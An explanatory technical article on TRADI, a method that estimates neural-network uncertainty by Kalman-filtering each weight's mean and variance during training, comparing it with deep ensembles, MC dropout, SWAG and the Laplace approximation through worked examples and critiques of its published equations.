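# TRADI: Estimating a Neural Network's Uncertainty by Tracking Its Weights During Training

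## The problem TRADI addresses

TRADI, short for "TRAcking of the weight DIstribution", is a method for estimating how uncertain a neural network is about its predictions. Gianni Franchi, Andrei Bursuc, Emanuel Aldea, Séverine Dubuisson and Isabelle Bloch described it in a preprint in December 2019, presented it at the European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV) in August 2020, and last revised the preprint in March 2021. They worked at French research institutions and at valeo.ai, the research lab of the car-parts maker Valeo.

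A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts the weights at random values and gradually adjusts them until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples. Normally only the final weights are kept. *TRADI* (Franchi, Bursuc and colleagues, 2019) keeps a running mean and variance for every weight during training, and uses them after training to draw a set of slightly different networks. If these networks disagree about an input, there is reason to doubt the prediction.

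### Why one trained network can be confidently wrong

An image classifier usually ends in a softmax, a function that converts raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. These look like probabilities, and people often read the largest as the network's confidence. But the softmax divides the total only among the classes in the training set, so there is no "none of these" option unless someone has added one. Franchi and colleagues give two examples of the resulting problem. One is a person in a cat costume, an ambiguous case on the border of two classes. The other is a plastic bag that a network classifies as a rock with high probability.

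*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) sketches how this overconfidence arises in a problem with two classes. The training examples constrain the network's raw score only within their range. Beyond it, the learned function continues in whatever direction it was heading. A point far from all the data can therefore receive a very large score, which the softmax turns into a probability of almost 1 even though no evidence supports it.

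In their slides for the ECCV talk on *TRADI*, Franchi, Bursuc and colleagues (2020) asked the audience to imagine an autonomous car whose perception system uses deep learning without any measure of uncertainty. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, describe a real accident from May 2016, the first death involving an assisted driving system, in which the perception system confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky. In a later interview, ENSTA Paris' *The unreasonable certainty of neural networks*, Franchi gave the example of a wild boar appearing at a bend in a country road, in front of a car whose network learned only road signs, cars and common obstacles. The network might recognize the boar as neither a tree nor a pedestrian, and the car might drive on.

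Franchi is now a research director at AMIAD, the French armed forces ministry's agency for defence AI, where he leads the Trustworthy AI group. He is also a professor at ENSTA Paris, an engineering school. His later work includes a software library for building and comparing uncertainty methods, described in *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025). On his personal web page, Franchi says the aim is models that "know when they don't know", to prevent overconfident, wrong decisions.

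### Two kinds of uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain for different reasons. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise in the observations, such as a poor sensor, motion blur, or an object too far away to make out. More training data of the same quality will not remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right. It arises when the training data are not enough to determine the model, so more data of the relevant kind would reduce it.

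Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be high in different parts of the same image. Kendall and Gal trained a network for semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, on street scenes. Its aleatoric uncertainty was higher along the outlines of objects and for distant objects, while its epistemic uncertainty was higher on pixels that were hard to interpret. In one case the network missed a footpath, and only the epistemic uncertainty rose there.

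The same authors argue that with the very large image collections common in deep learning, modelling aleatoric uncertainty is usually more effective, since so much data removes most of the epistemic uncertainty. But they make an important exception that leaves a role for methods like TRADI, which is that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify inputs unlike anything in the training data. Even a million photographs of roads would not prepare a network for the boar if none of them showed one. Such inputs are called *out-of-distribution* (OOD). The plastic bag is a clear example, but the cat costume is less so, since the difficulty may come partly from the picture itself and partly from the lack of similar pictures in the training data.

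### Averaging over many possible networks

Epistemic uncertainty has a natural expression in Bayesian statistics. Write w for the full list of weights and D for the training data. One begins with a prior P(w), a distribution describing which weights seem plausible before any data arrive, often a Gaussian centred on zero. The data then reweight it by Bayes' rule:

P(w | D) = P(D | w) P(w) / P(D)

The result, P(w | D), is the *posterior over weights*. It gives high probability to weight settings that fit the data and that the prior did not rule out. If many quite different settings fit about equally well, the posterior is wide.

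Ordinary training uses a single point in this distribution. As Franchi and colleagues describe it in their slides, training looks for the w that maximises log P(D | w) + log P(w), which is the peak of the posterior. With a Gaussian prior, the second term is, up to a constant, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, known as L2 regularisation or weight decay. Standard training is therefore already partly Bayesian, but it discards the width of the distribution.

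To use the width, one lets every possible network vote, in proportion to its posterior probability. For a new input x and a possible answer y,

P(y | x, D) = ∫ P(y | x, w) P(w | D) dw ≈ (1/N) Σⱼ P(y | x, wⱼ)

where w₁ to w_N are N settings of the weights drawn at random from the posterior. The integral on the left runs over all networks. The sum on the right replaces it with an average over a manageable handful.

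A made-up example shows why averaging several networks helps. Suppose four plausible networks all fit the training data, and for some strange input they produce raw scores of 8, 5, −3 and −6 in favour of class A over class B. After the softmax, the first two give class A a probability above 0.99, and the last two give it less than 0.05. Each prediction is confident on its own, but the average is about 0.51, which reflects the uncertainty about this input. On a familiar input, the training data would have made the four predictions roughly agree, and their average would have stayed confident.

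The average alone does not show which kind of uncertainty is present. Four networks that each gave class A a probability of 0.51 would produce the same average, but the ambiguity would then lie in the input, not in the choice of model. Distinguishing the two cases requires looking at how much the networks' predictions differ.

### Why nobody computes the exact posterior

Bayes' rule is hard to apply to a neural network because of its denominator, P(D). This is the integral of P(D | w) P(w) over every possible setting of the weights, and Kendall and Gal note that it has no closed-form solution. Brute force is also impractical, because trying just ten values for each weight in a network of one million weights means evaluating 10 to the power of 1,000,000 networks on the whole training set. Modern vision networks often have tens of millions of weights.

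Markov chain Monte Carlo methods avoid computing the denominator. They sample sets of weights, visiting each region of weight space roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. Radford Neal applied them to neural networks in the 1990s, but Franchi and colleagues consider them computationally intractable for networks with many millions of weights. Variational inference starts with a simple family of distributions and searches for the member closest to the posterior. Gal and Ghahramani objected that the variational methods of the day doubled the number of parameters for a network of the same size and took longer to converge, and Franchi and colleagues consider them limited to medium-sized networks. So by 2020 most people who wanted uncertainty estimates from a large vision network chose between two cruder methods.

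### Deep ensembles

The first approach was to train several networks and average their predictions. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) recommended five networks as a default in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. Every network has the same architecture and trains on the whole training set, so the only differences are the random starting weights and the random order of the examples. These are enough to produce different trained networks, because training has many possible end points and different starts lead to different ones. They also tried giving each network its own random resample of the data, a standard technique with other kinds of model, but this made the results worse. Such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and neural networks need a lot of data.

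The final step is an average of the same form as the sum above, but the separately trained networks are not draws from the posterior. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented the method as a non-Bayesian alternative. They argued that Bayesian averaging assumes the true model is among the candidates and gradually settles on the best one, whereas an ensemble combines its members into a model more powerful than any of them, which may work better when none of the candidates is true.

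Franchi and colleagues call ensembles arguably the top performers for measuring epistemic uncertainty, but they object to the computation required. An ensemble of N networks has to be trained N times, and the networks used for segmentation or object detection take a lot of computation to train even once. On one of their street-scene benchmarks, a single network took a little over 13 hours to train and the ensemble took 132 hours. Developers also usually update such models when new recordings arrive, and each time they have to retrain every member of the ensemble.

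In *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers*, Gabetni, Curci and colleagues (2025), including Franchi, still describe deep ensembles as the gold standard for accuracy and calibration, and look for a way to reduce the computation and storage they require. The problem has grown with the very large pre-trained models now in use, because each ensemble member may need separate pre-training as well as its own storage and its own run at test time.

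### MC dropout

The method that takes less computation is *MC dropout*, short for Monte Carlo dropout. It is based on dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at every step so that the output doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training. Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on, running the same input through the network many times with different units switched off on each pass, and averaging the outputs. MC dropout needs no second training run and works on any existing network trained with dropout.

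They also gave it a Bayesian justification by showing that training with dropout amounts to variational inference in a deep Gaussian process, a model that places a probability distribution over functions. The random removals act as draws from an approximate posterior. One of their demonstrations used about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Far beyond the end of the data, an ordinary dropout network predicted an absurd value with confidence. With MC dropout, the same network's prediction was still absurd but had a wide margin of uncertainty.

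The TRADI paper calls MC dropout the most popular Bayesian neural network of its time because it is fast and simple, but lists several drawbacks. The network must contain dropout layers, so the method does not suit every architecture. Dropout helps less in convolutional layers, which dominate computer vision, and engineers must choose carefully where to put it. The paper also repeats a criticism from earlier work that the uncertainty does not shrink as training goes on.

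Under dropout, a weight equals its learned value m with probability q and zero otherwise, so its variance is q(1 − q)m². At a dropout rate of 10%, the standard deviation is 0.3 times the size of m, whether the network has seen a thousand images or a million. The dropout rate alone sets this relative spread. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had raised a similar doubt about rates that are not tuned on the training data, since any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on those data. The objection is weaker than it first appears, because a network can learn weights for which losing a few units hardly changes the output on familiar images. The spread of its *predictions* can then shrink even though the relative spread of its weights does not. Some later variants also learn the dropout rate.

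### The path that training throws away

So in 2020 one could have good estimates for the price of many trainings, or weaker ones for the price of one. Franchi and colleagues looked for the missing information in a place where it was free. Training proceeds in steps. At each one the computer takes a small random batch of examples, works out the gradient (how the error on that batch would change if each weight moved slightly) and shifts the weights accordingly:

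w(t) = w(t − 1) − η × gradient

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A typical run takes many thousands of these steps, and at the end the engineer saves only the last w. TRADI proposes that the sequence of discarded values contains information about the region around the last w, and hence about how uncertain the weights are.

Different batches pull a weight in different directions. When these directions are similar, the weight moves steadily and settles, but when they conflict, it keeps jittering, and its final value depends partly on which batch came last. Since the weights start as random draws from a Gaussian, TRADI assumes that each one stays Gaussian throughout training, so that a mean and a variance describe it completely. It updates both at every step with equations borrowed from the Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a changing quantity from noisy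 measurements. Earlier methods, most prominently SWAG, had fitted distributions to weights collected late in training, but the authors thought these snapshots were too sparse for a space with so many dimensions.

TRADI saves computation only during training. Each network sampled from the tracked distribution must process every new input separately, as each member of an ensemble does, so running twenty sampled networks takes as much computation as running twenty trained ones.

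A weight's jitter during training may not measure its uncertainty, for two reasons. First, the jitter depends on the learning rate and the batch size, neither of which appears in the posterior. The learning rate affects the length of each step, and the batch size affects the noise in it. Second, a weight that the data have no bearing on has a gradient of zero, so plain gradient steps never move it from its starting value, even though its posterior is as wide as its prior.

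## How TRADI tracks weights and samples networks

TRADI updates the tracked mean and variance of every weight after each training step, without changing the training itself. The updates follow the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960.

### The Kalman filter

The filter alternates between a prediction and a correction. Suppose a navigation system predicts from a car's last position and speed that the car is now 100 metres along a road, and the variance of this prediction is 4. A satellite reading puts the car at 106 metres, with a variance of 12. The Kalman gain determines how much the reading counts:

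gain = prediction variance / (prediction variance + measurement variance) = 4 / (4 + 12) = 0.25

The filter therefore moves its estimate a quarter of the way from the prediction to the reading, to 101.5 metres. The variance of the estimate falls to (1 − 0.25) × 4 = 3. Before the next reading, the variance rises by a fixed amount, called the state noise, because the car may have sped up or slowed down.

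Franchi and colleagues note in their supplement that the filter is an optimal estimator if the quantity it estimates and its measurement both follow linear equations, and the noises that disturb them are Gaussian and independent of each other.

### The update for one weight

In TRADI the hidden quantity is the mean of a weight's distribution, and the measurement is the value the weight actually has. Write μ for the tracked mean, σ² for the tracked variance and g for the gradient on the current batch. Training first moves the weight w by −ηg, where η is again the learning rate. This is plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). TRADI then predicts that the mean makes the same move, and corrects the prediction towards the new weight with gain Q:

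predicted mean: μ⁻ = μ(t − 1) − ηg(t)

corrected mean: μ(t) = (1 − Q)μ⁻ + Q w(t)

The variance has its own gain, R:

predicted variance: v⁻ = σ²(t − 1) + (ηg(t))²

corrected variance: σ²(t) = (1 − R)v⁻ + R(w(t)² − μ(t)²)

The last bracket serves as the measurement because a variance equals the average of the square minus the square of the average. A single value of the weight gives only a crude estimate of that variance.

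Each gain depends on two settings that the engineer chooses, the state noise s and the measurement noise m. The filter's own uncertainty P starts at zero, and every step repeats three operations:

P⁻ = P + s, gain = P⁻ / (P⁻ + m), P = (1 − gain)P⁻

The gains don't depend on the weights or the gradients, so they follow a fixed schedule whatever the training data contain, and they level off over time. If s is half of m, the gain rises from 0.33 to 0.45 to 0.49 and approaches 0.5. If s is a hundredth of m, it approaches about 0.095.

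Franchi and colleagues treat every weight as Gaussian, and in their slides they also assume that weights in different layers are independent at all times. The tracked mean starts at zero, and the tracked variance starts at the variance used to randomly initialize the layer's weights.

The equations are linear only because they treat the gradient as a known external input, although it actually depends on the weights. When a weight drifts above its best value, the gradient tends to push it back, which keeps the weight from drifting far. The predicted variance doesn't include this effect, so without correction it could only grow. TRADI's correction step limits the growth by multiplying the predicted variance by 1 − R.

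### Three steps by hand

This example uses a learning rate of 0.1, both gains fixed at 0.5, a weight of 0.3, a tracked mean of 0 and a tracked variance of 0.04. A gradient of 1 moves the weight to 0.2 and the predicted mean to −0.1, and the corrected mean is halfway between them, at 0.05. The predicted variance is 0.04 + 0.1² = 0.05 and the measured variance is 0.2² − 0.05² = 0.0375, so the corrected variance is halfway between them, at about 0.0438. The table also includes two more steps, with gradients of −0.5 and 0.8.

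| Step | Gradient | Weight | Predicted mean | Corrected mean | Weight minus mean | Predicted variance | Measured variance | Corrected variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.3 | – | 0 | 0.3 | – | – | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.0375 | 0.0438 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.0463 | 0.0319 | 0.0391 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.095 | 0.1325 | 0.0375 | 0.0455 | 0.0113 | 0.0284 |

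### What the tracked mean and variance become

The gap between the weight and its tracked mean halves at every step in the table, although the gradients differ in size and sign. Under plain SGD this holds in general, as one can derive from the printed equations by subtracting the corrected mean from the weight:

w(t) − μ(t) = (1 − Q)(w(t − 1) − μ(t − 1))

The same gradient step moves both the tracked mean and the weight, so it cancels out of the gap between them. With a gain of 0.5, the gap falls below a millionth of its starting size in 20 steps; with a gain of 0.095, it takes about 140. Training lasts for thousands of steps, so by the end the tracked mean is the trained weight. A Kalman filter is useful when the prediction and the measurement have separate errors, but here they share the same gradient, so the filter only removes the error from the random starting value.

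The variance simplifies as well. Once the mean and the weight coincide, the measurement w² − μ² is zero, and what remains is

σ²(t) = (1 − R)(σ²(t − 1) + (ηg(t))²)

Writing a for 1 − R and expanding this gives

σ²(t) = a(ηg(t))² + a²(ηg(t − 1))² + a³(ηg(t − 2))² + …

This is a running average of the squared update steps, with recent steps counting most, multiplied by the constant (1 − R)/R. With a gain of 0.5, 97% of the average's total weighting falls on the last five steps, and with a gain of 0.095 it falls on the last 35. The tracked variance therefore mostly describes the end of training, unless the gain is tiny. Covering about a thousand steps would require a gain near 0.001, which in turn requires a state noise about a millionth of the measurement noise.

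The constant in front matters just as much. It is 1 at a gain of 0.5 and 9.5 at a gain of 0.095, so lowering the gain from the first value to the second makes the standard deviation of every weight about three times as large on the same data. The supplement by Franchi and colleagues discusses parameter choices but gives no values for the four noise settings (two for the mean and two for the variance), so a reader cannot reproduce how widely the sampled networks spread.

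Squaring also discards the sign of each step. Gradients of 1, 1, 1, 1 produce the same tracked variance as gradients of 1, −1, 1, −1, although the first weight moves steadily in one direction and the second moves back and forth. Only the back-and-forth movement was supposed to indicate uncertainty. A proper variance would subtract the square of the average gradient. Franchi and colleagues include such a term when they derive the covariance between two weights, but their update rule omits it. The omission probably matters less late in training, when average gradients are closer to zero.

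### Adam and momentum

The cancellation is exact only with plain SGD. Momentum carries part of each earlier step into the next one, and Adam also rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients. With either one, the weight's step is no longer −ηg. If the prediction still uses −ηg, as in the printed algorithm, the tracked mean lags behind the weight. This could have occurred in TRADI's early experiments, where Adam was the default optimiser, although the runs on the image sets CIFAR-10 and CamVid used SGD.

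With a learning rate of 0.1, Adam can move a weight by about 0.1 in a step even if the gradient is only 0.001. The prediction would shift by only 0.0001, so the corrected mean would be close to (1 − Q)μ(t − 1) + Q w(t), an ordinary moving average of the weight's recent values. The measurement w² − μ² would also no longer vanish. For a weight fluctuating around a fixed level, the measurement's long-run average is the variance of the weight minus the smaller variance of the moving average.

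So the filter may come closer to measuring real jitter under Adam than under plain SGD, although a single measurement can be negative, which is impossible for a variance. If an implementation used Adam's actual step in the prediction, the cancellation would return.

### Conflicting versions in print

The printed equations contain slips, some of which would change the result. A harmless one is in the measurement equation for the variance, which Franchi and colleagues write as w² = σ² − μ² plus noise. The minus sign should be a plus, but their algorithm correctly subtracts μ² from w² to obtain the measured variance.

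The prediction step for the variance has a more serious problem, because it appears in three versions. The supplement's equations add (ηg)², as above. The algorithm in the same supplement adds η²(g − μ)², which subtracts the mean of a weight from a gradient, a different kind of quantity. Franchi's (2022) course slides, *Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning*, have (ηg)² − η²μ². The last two versions look like the proper formula for the variance of a step, with the mean weight written where the mean gradient belongs.

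The difference is visible when a weight has settled at 0.5 and its gradient is zero, with the learning rate still at 0.1 and the gain still at 0.5.

- Adding (ηg)² lets the variance decay to zero.
- Adding η²(g − μ)² makes it settle at 0.0025. The standard deviation is then 0.05, a tenth of the weight's size, however much data the network has seen. MC dropout ties a weight's spread to its size in much the same way.
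- Adding (ηg)² − η²μ² drives the variance to −0.0025, which is impossible.

Of the three versions, only the plain (ηg)² behaves sensibly here. Franchi and colleagues' project page links to code, and the code that produced the published results would show which version they ran and with what noise settings.

### Correlations between weights

The tracked variances determine how much each weight varies across sampled networks, but not whether weights vary together. For small networks, with fewer than 100 neurons in each layer, Franchi and colleagues also track the covariances between weights in the same layer. At every step, the predicted covariance of two weights changes by η² times the product of their gradients, so weights whose gradients usually share a sign acquire a positive covariance. The number of covariances grows with the square of the number of weights. A layer that connects 100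 neurons to another 100 has 10,000 weights, which make about 50 million pairs.

In larger networks TRADI replaces the tracked covariance with a formula. The correlation between two weights depends only on how close their values are:

correlation = exp(−(w₁ − w₂)² / 2ℓ²)

This is a Gaussian kernel of width ℓ, which TRADI sets to 1. The correlation no longer depends on how the two gradients behaved during training. Two weights that both equal 0.05 get a correlation of 1, and weights of −1 and 2 get a correlation of 0.01, whether or not the weights in each pair moved together.

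A full table of these correlations would still be too large to store. Rahimi and Recht, in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, had proposed a way round this for other kernel methods. Each input is turned into a short list of random features, such that multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives approximately the kernel. TRADI uses N = 10 features for each weight:

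zᵢ(w) = √(2/N) cos(θᵢw + φᵢ)

TRADI draws the frequencies θᵢ from a Gaussian and the phases φᵢ from a uniform distribution between 0 and 2π. According to *Relative Error Embeddings for the Gaussian Kernel Distance* (2016), a kernel of width ℓ needs frequencies with variance 1/ℓ². The TRADI paper gives the variance as ℓ², but the two are equal when ℓ = 1, the width TRADI uses.

A more accurate type of feature pairs the sine and cosine of each frequency and needs no random phase. *On the Error of Random Fourier Features* (2015) shows that for the Gaussian kernel the paired features have lower variance, because random phases add noise. With only ten features, this noise multiplies each weight's variance by (2/N) Σ cos²(θᵢw + φᵢ), which averages 1 over random choices of frequency and phase but has a standard deviation of about 0.22. Since most weights in a network have similar values, the factor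 is nearly the same for all of them, and one unlucky set of phases makes the whole ensemble too wide or too narrow. With sine and cosine pairs, the factor would be exactly 1.

### Drawing a network

To draw a network, TRADI takes ten random numbers m₁ to m₁₀ from a standard Gaussian and sets each new weight to

w̃ = μ + σ f(w), where f(w) = Σᵢ mᵢ zᵢ(w)

Here f is a smooth random curve, and the same curve determines the shift of every weight in the network. Its shape matters little because the weights span only a short stretch of it. In a layer with 200 inputs, the usual random initialization gives weights a standard deviation of 0.1, and wider layers have smaller weights. The shifts for weights of 0.05 and −0.05 have a correlation of exp(−0.005), or 0.995. If f has a value of 1.2 and a slope of −0.8 at zero, these weights shift by 1.16 and 1.24 of their own standard deviations, respectively.

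One draw therefore moves nearly all the weights in the same direction, each in proportion to its spread. Twenty sampled networks then lie roughly on a single line in weight space, and that line passes through the trained network if the training was plain SGD. Some parameters deviate from this pattern, such as the scale factors in batch normalisation layers. These usually start at 1, and the kernel gives a parameter of 1 a correlation of only 0.61 with a weight near zero.

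Franchi and colleagues found that using more than ten features gave similar performance and that other kernel widths made no substantial difference. One would expect both results if a single direction dominates. Widths above 1 only move the correlations closer to 1, and the width would have to be about 0.1 to lower the correlation between 0.05 and −0.05 to 0.61.

The sampling formula also conflicts with the assumption that layers are independent. As printed, it applies one set of ten random numbers to the entire network, so two weights of similar value are almost perfectly correlated even if they belong to different layers. Drawing ten new numbers for each layer would restore the independence. The weights within each layer would still move nearly together, but a network with 50 layers would vary in about 50 directions instead of one, which would make the ensemble considerably more varied.

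### Averaging the predictions

Many vision networks contain batch normalisation (BatchNorm) layers, which rescale the network's activations using averages and variances measured on the training data. These statistics are specific to the trained weights and don't fit a sampled network, so TRADI updates them for each sampled network before testing by running data through it again. As a rule of thumb, a pass without gradients takes about a third of the computation of a training pass. Updating twenty networks on the full training set would therefore take about as much computation as seven extra rounds of training.

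In its early experiments, TRADI averaged the class probabilities of 20 sampled networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), 15 on CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and 10 on CamVid (street scenes).

To predict a number, each sampled network outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian, and TRADI's prediction is an equal mixture of these Gaussians. The mixture's variance is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means. If two networks predict means of 10 and 14, each with a variance of 1, the mixture has a mean of 12 and a variance of 1 + 4 = 5. The 1 is the aleatoric part, and the 4 is the epistemic part, which comes from the difference between the networks' means.

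### Memory and running cost

Like Adam, TRADI stores two extra numbers per weight during training, in this case a tracked mean and variance. The WideResNet-28-10 used on CIFAR-10 has about 36.5 million weights, which take up 146 megabytes at the usual 32-bit precision. The means and variances add 292 megabytes. The gains need almost no storage, since one pair can serve all the weights if they share the same noise settings.

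After training, an engineer can sample the networks once and store them all. Fifteen copies of this WideResNet take up 2.2 gigabytes, as much as a deep ensemble of the same size. Alternatively, the engineer can store the trained weights, tracked means and tracked variances, which take up about 440 megabytes, plus the few random numbers and BatchNorm statistics that define each sampled network. The engineer then rebuilds each network when needed, which saves storage but adds computation at test time.

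## How TRADI differs from other low-cost Bayesian methods

Under plain SGD, TRADI gives each weight a spread that depends on its last few training steps. Other lightweight methods take their spread from the weight values reached late in training, from the curvature of the loss, or from small differences between networks that share most of their weights. The table compares the computing resources these methods need when N networks contribute to each prediction, with a deep ensemble for reference.

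| Method | Source of the spread | Training | Extra storage | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADI | Squared training steps, mostly the last few | One run, 18% slower | 2 numbers per weight | N passes |
| SWAG | Snapshots of the weights from late training | One run with a changed learning rate | K + 2 numbers per weight | N passes |
| Last-layer Laplace | Curvature of the loss | One ordinary run, then a curvature calculation | Covariance matrix of the last layer | 1 pass |
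| IVON | Gaussian fitted during training | One run, about as fast as Adam | About the same as Adam | N passes |
| BatchEnsemble | Learned differences between members | One run, about 30% slower | Two short vectors per layer and member | One batched pass |
| LP-BNN | Random variation in those vectors | One run, 33% slower | The same, plus a small encoder and decoder per layer | One batched pass |
| ABNN | Random noise in normalisation layers | Brief fine-tuning of a trained network | Very little | N passes |
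| Deep ensemble | Separate random starts | N runs | N networks | N passes |

The percentages are from a test on street scenes in *Encoding the latent posterior of Bayesian Neural Networks for uncertainty quantification* (Franchi, Bursuc and colleagues, 2020), which compared several methods with four networks each. One pass through the training set (an epoch) took 1,506 seconds for a single network, 1,782 with TRADI and 1,983 with BatchEnsemble. At test time, TRADI was slower than BatchEnsemble, taking 0.84 seconds per image compared with 0.56. A single network took 0.21.

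### SWAG

SWAG is the method most similar to TRADI, since it also fits a Gaussian to the weights a network passes through during training. *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov et al., 2019) built it on stochastic weight averaging, an earlier technique that continues to train an already trained network at a high, constant learning rate and averages the weights along the way. The high rate keeps the network moving among good solutions. Ordinary training is thought to stop near the edge of a region of such solutions, and the average should lie closer to the centre.

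SWAG takes snapshots of the network during training and keeps a running average of each weight and of its square. In their experiments on the CIFAR image sets, Maddox and colleagues took 140 snapshots, one after each epoch from 161 to 300. If four snapshots of a weight are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, SWAG's mean is 0.25 and the average square is 0.075, so the variance is 0.075 − 0.25² = 0.0125. TRADI's tracked mean would be the final value, 0.4. The order of the snapshots doesn't affect SWAG's variance, so a weight that climbs steadily from 0.1 to 0.4 gets the same variance as one that moves back and forth among the same values.

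SWAG also records how weights move together. At each snapshot it subtracts the running average from the full list of weights, and it stores the last K of these deviations. A sampled network is then

w̃ = w̄ + (1/√2) σz + (1/√(2(K − 1))) Σᵢ dᵢuᵢ

Here w̄ is the average, σ is the standard deviation of each weight, and z is a separate random number for every weight. Each dᵢ is a stored deviation, and uᵢ is a random number that all the weights share. The factors of √2 halve the variance of each part, because each part on its own has the full variance of the weights. With K = 20, the sampled networks vary in 20 shared directions and also independently in every weight. By contrast, TRADI's sampling formula moves nearly all the weights along a single direction.

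The extra detail takes more storage. For the WideResNet used on CIFAR-10, 20 deviations and two averages need 3.2 gigabytes, eleven times as much as TRADI's means and variances. The deviations and averages can be stored outside the graphics card's memory.

Maddox and colleagues checked the shape of SWAG's distribution by moving the weights of a 164-layer network away from the SWAG average, along the directions in which SWAG had the most variance, and measuring the loss. The loss rose more slowly in directions with a larger variance, as it should if the spread reflects the posterior. A version of SWAG with only a separate variance for each weight had almost no spread in these directions. They also warned that SWAG probably underestimates the variance in random directions, because training covers only a small part of the weight space.

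### Are late snapshots too sparse?

TRADI updates its statistics at every training step, but the formulas derived for its mean and variance suggest that it uses less of the training path than SWAG does. Franchi and colleagues present the step-by-step statistics as a remedy for SWAG's sparse snapshots, and they are right that 140 points can't fully describe a distribution over 36.5 million weights.

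At a gain of 0.095, TRADI's variance depends mostly on about 35 training steps. That is less than a tenth of an epoch on CIFAR-10, which has 391 steps per epoch with 50,000 training images and batches of 128. SWAG's snapshots span 140 epochs, or nearly 55,000 steps.

This difference affects how precisely each method estimates the variances. A variance estimated from n independent Gaussian values has a relative error of about √(2/n), which is 12% for SWAG with 140 snapshots. TRADI's weighted average is as precise as an equally weighted average over (2 − R)/R steps, where R is the gain. A gain of 0.095 gives 20 steps and a relative error of about 32%, while a gain of 0.5 gives 3 steps and an error of about 82%. SWAG's actual error is larger than 12% because successive snapshots are not fully independent.

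TRADI therefore needs little of the training history. With these gains, an engineer could start tracking a few hundred steps before the end of training and get almost the same result. The sampled networks also stay close to the trained one, because at a gain of 0.5 a weight's tracked standard deviation is about the size of one recent training step.

### When the path of SGD resembles a posterior

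Collecting more weights along the training path helps only if their distribution roughly matches the posterior. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) worked out the conditions under which it does in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*.

With a constant learning rate, SGD first heads towards an optimum and then keeps moving around it. The noise in the gradients pushes a weight away from its best value, and the slope of the loss pulls it back. Once the two balance, the weight's positions follow a stable distribution. Take a single weight and write h for the curvature of the loss (how fast the gradient changes as the weight moves), c for the variance of the gradient noise from one example, b for the batch size and n for the number of training examples. Then

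variance of SGD's positions = ηc / (2bh)

variance of the posterior = 1 / (nh)

These are equal when the learning rate η is 2b/(nc). For c = 1, a batch size b of 128, and n = 50,000 examples, η must be about 0.005.

The result rests on four assumptions:

- The gradient noise is Gaussian.
- The noise has the same covariance everywhere near the optimum.
- The steps are small.
- The loss is shaped like a bowl that curves upwards in every direction.

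Even then, a single learning rate matches the posterior for every weight only if the noise c is the same for all of them. If it isn't, multiplying the gradients by a scaled inverse of the full noise covariance matrix gives samples from the exact posterior, as Mandt and colleagues proved. They tested this with a linear regression on 45,730 protein measurements. The KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match, was about 1,001 with the best single learning rate and 1.8 with the full matrix. That matrix is impractical for a large network because it has a row and a column for every weight.

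Maddox and colleagues found that deep networks violate these assumptions. At the end of training, the loss of their 164-layer network still curved downwards in some directions, and the eigenvalues of its curvature matrix ranged from −272 to 3,580. The learning rate the theory recommends was also about ten times too high to use. SWAG's good fit along the directions they plotted is therefore an experimental result that no theorem guarantees.

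### Laplace and TRADI order the variances differently

SWAG measures how widely a weight's values spread during training, while TRADI measures how large its steps are. Comparing TRADI with the Laplace approximation shows why this difference matters. The Laplace approximation, which David MacKay applied to neural networks in 1992, treats the trained weights as the peak of the posterior and fits a Gaussian there whose covariance is the inverse of the curvature matrix. For a single weight, this gives the posterior variance above, 1/(nh). If a small change in a weight sharply raises the loss, the data determine that weight precisely and its variance is small.

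In a linear regression with two uncorrelated inputs, suppose input A has a typical size of 10, input B has a typical size of 1, and the noise in the target has a variance of 1. The curvature for each weight is the average square of its input, so 100 for A and 1 for B. Laplace therefore gives A's weight one hundredth of the variance it gives B's.

The gradient for each weight is the prediction error multiplied by that weight's input. Near the optimum, the average squared gradient is therefore also 100 for A and 1 for B. TRADI's variance is proportional to the squared gradient, so it is about 100 times as large for A as for B, even though the data determine A more precisely.

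This link between squared gradients and curvature also holds in other models under ideal conditions. Mandt and colleagues assume it when the data come from the model and there are enough of them. No one has established it as a general rule for deep networks. The next table also includes the case where both weights have the same gradient noise. Its entries are derived for plain SGD with small steps, and each ratio lists the variance of the weight with curvature 100 first.

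| Method | Noise proportional to curvature | Same noise for both weights |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 1 to 100 | 1 to 100 |
| Positions of SGD, as in SWAG | 1 to 1 | 1 to 100 |
| TRADI | about 100 to 1 | about 1 to 1 |

Maddox and colleagues considered a similar problem for SWAG, that SGD might swing more widely where the loss is steep and so invert the variances. They simulated SGD on a two-dimensional, bowl-shaped loss with equal noise in all directions, and the positions settled into the correct distribution. In steep directions, the stronger pull back to the optimum keeps the positions close together. TRADI's formula adds up squared steps even when the steps cancel out, so this pull doesn't reduce its variance.

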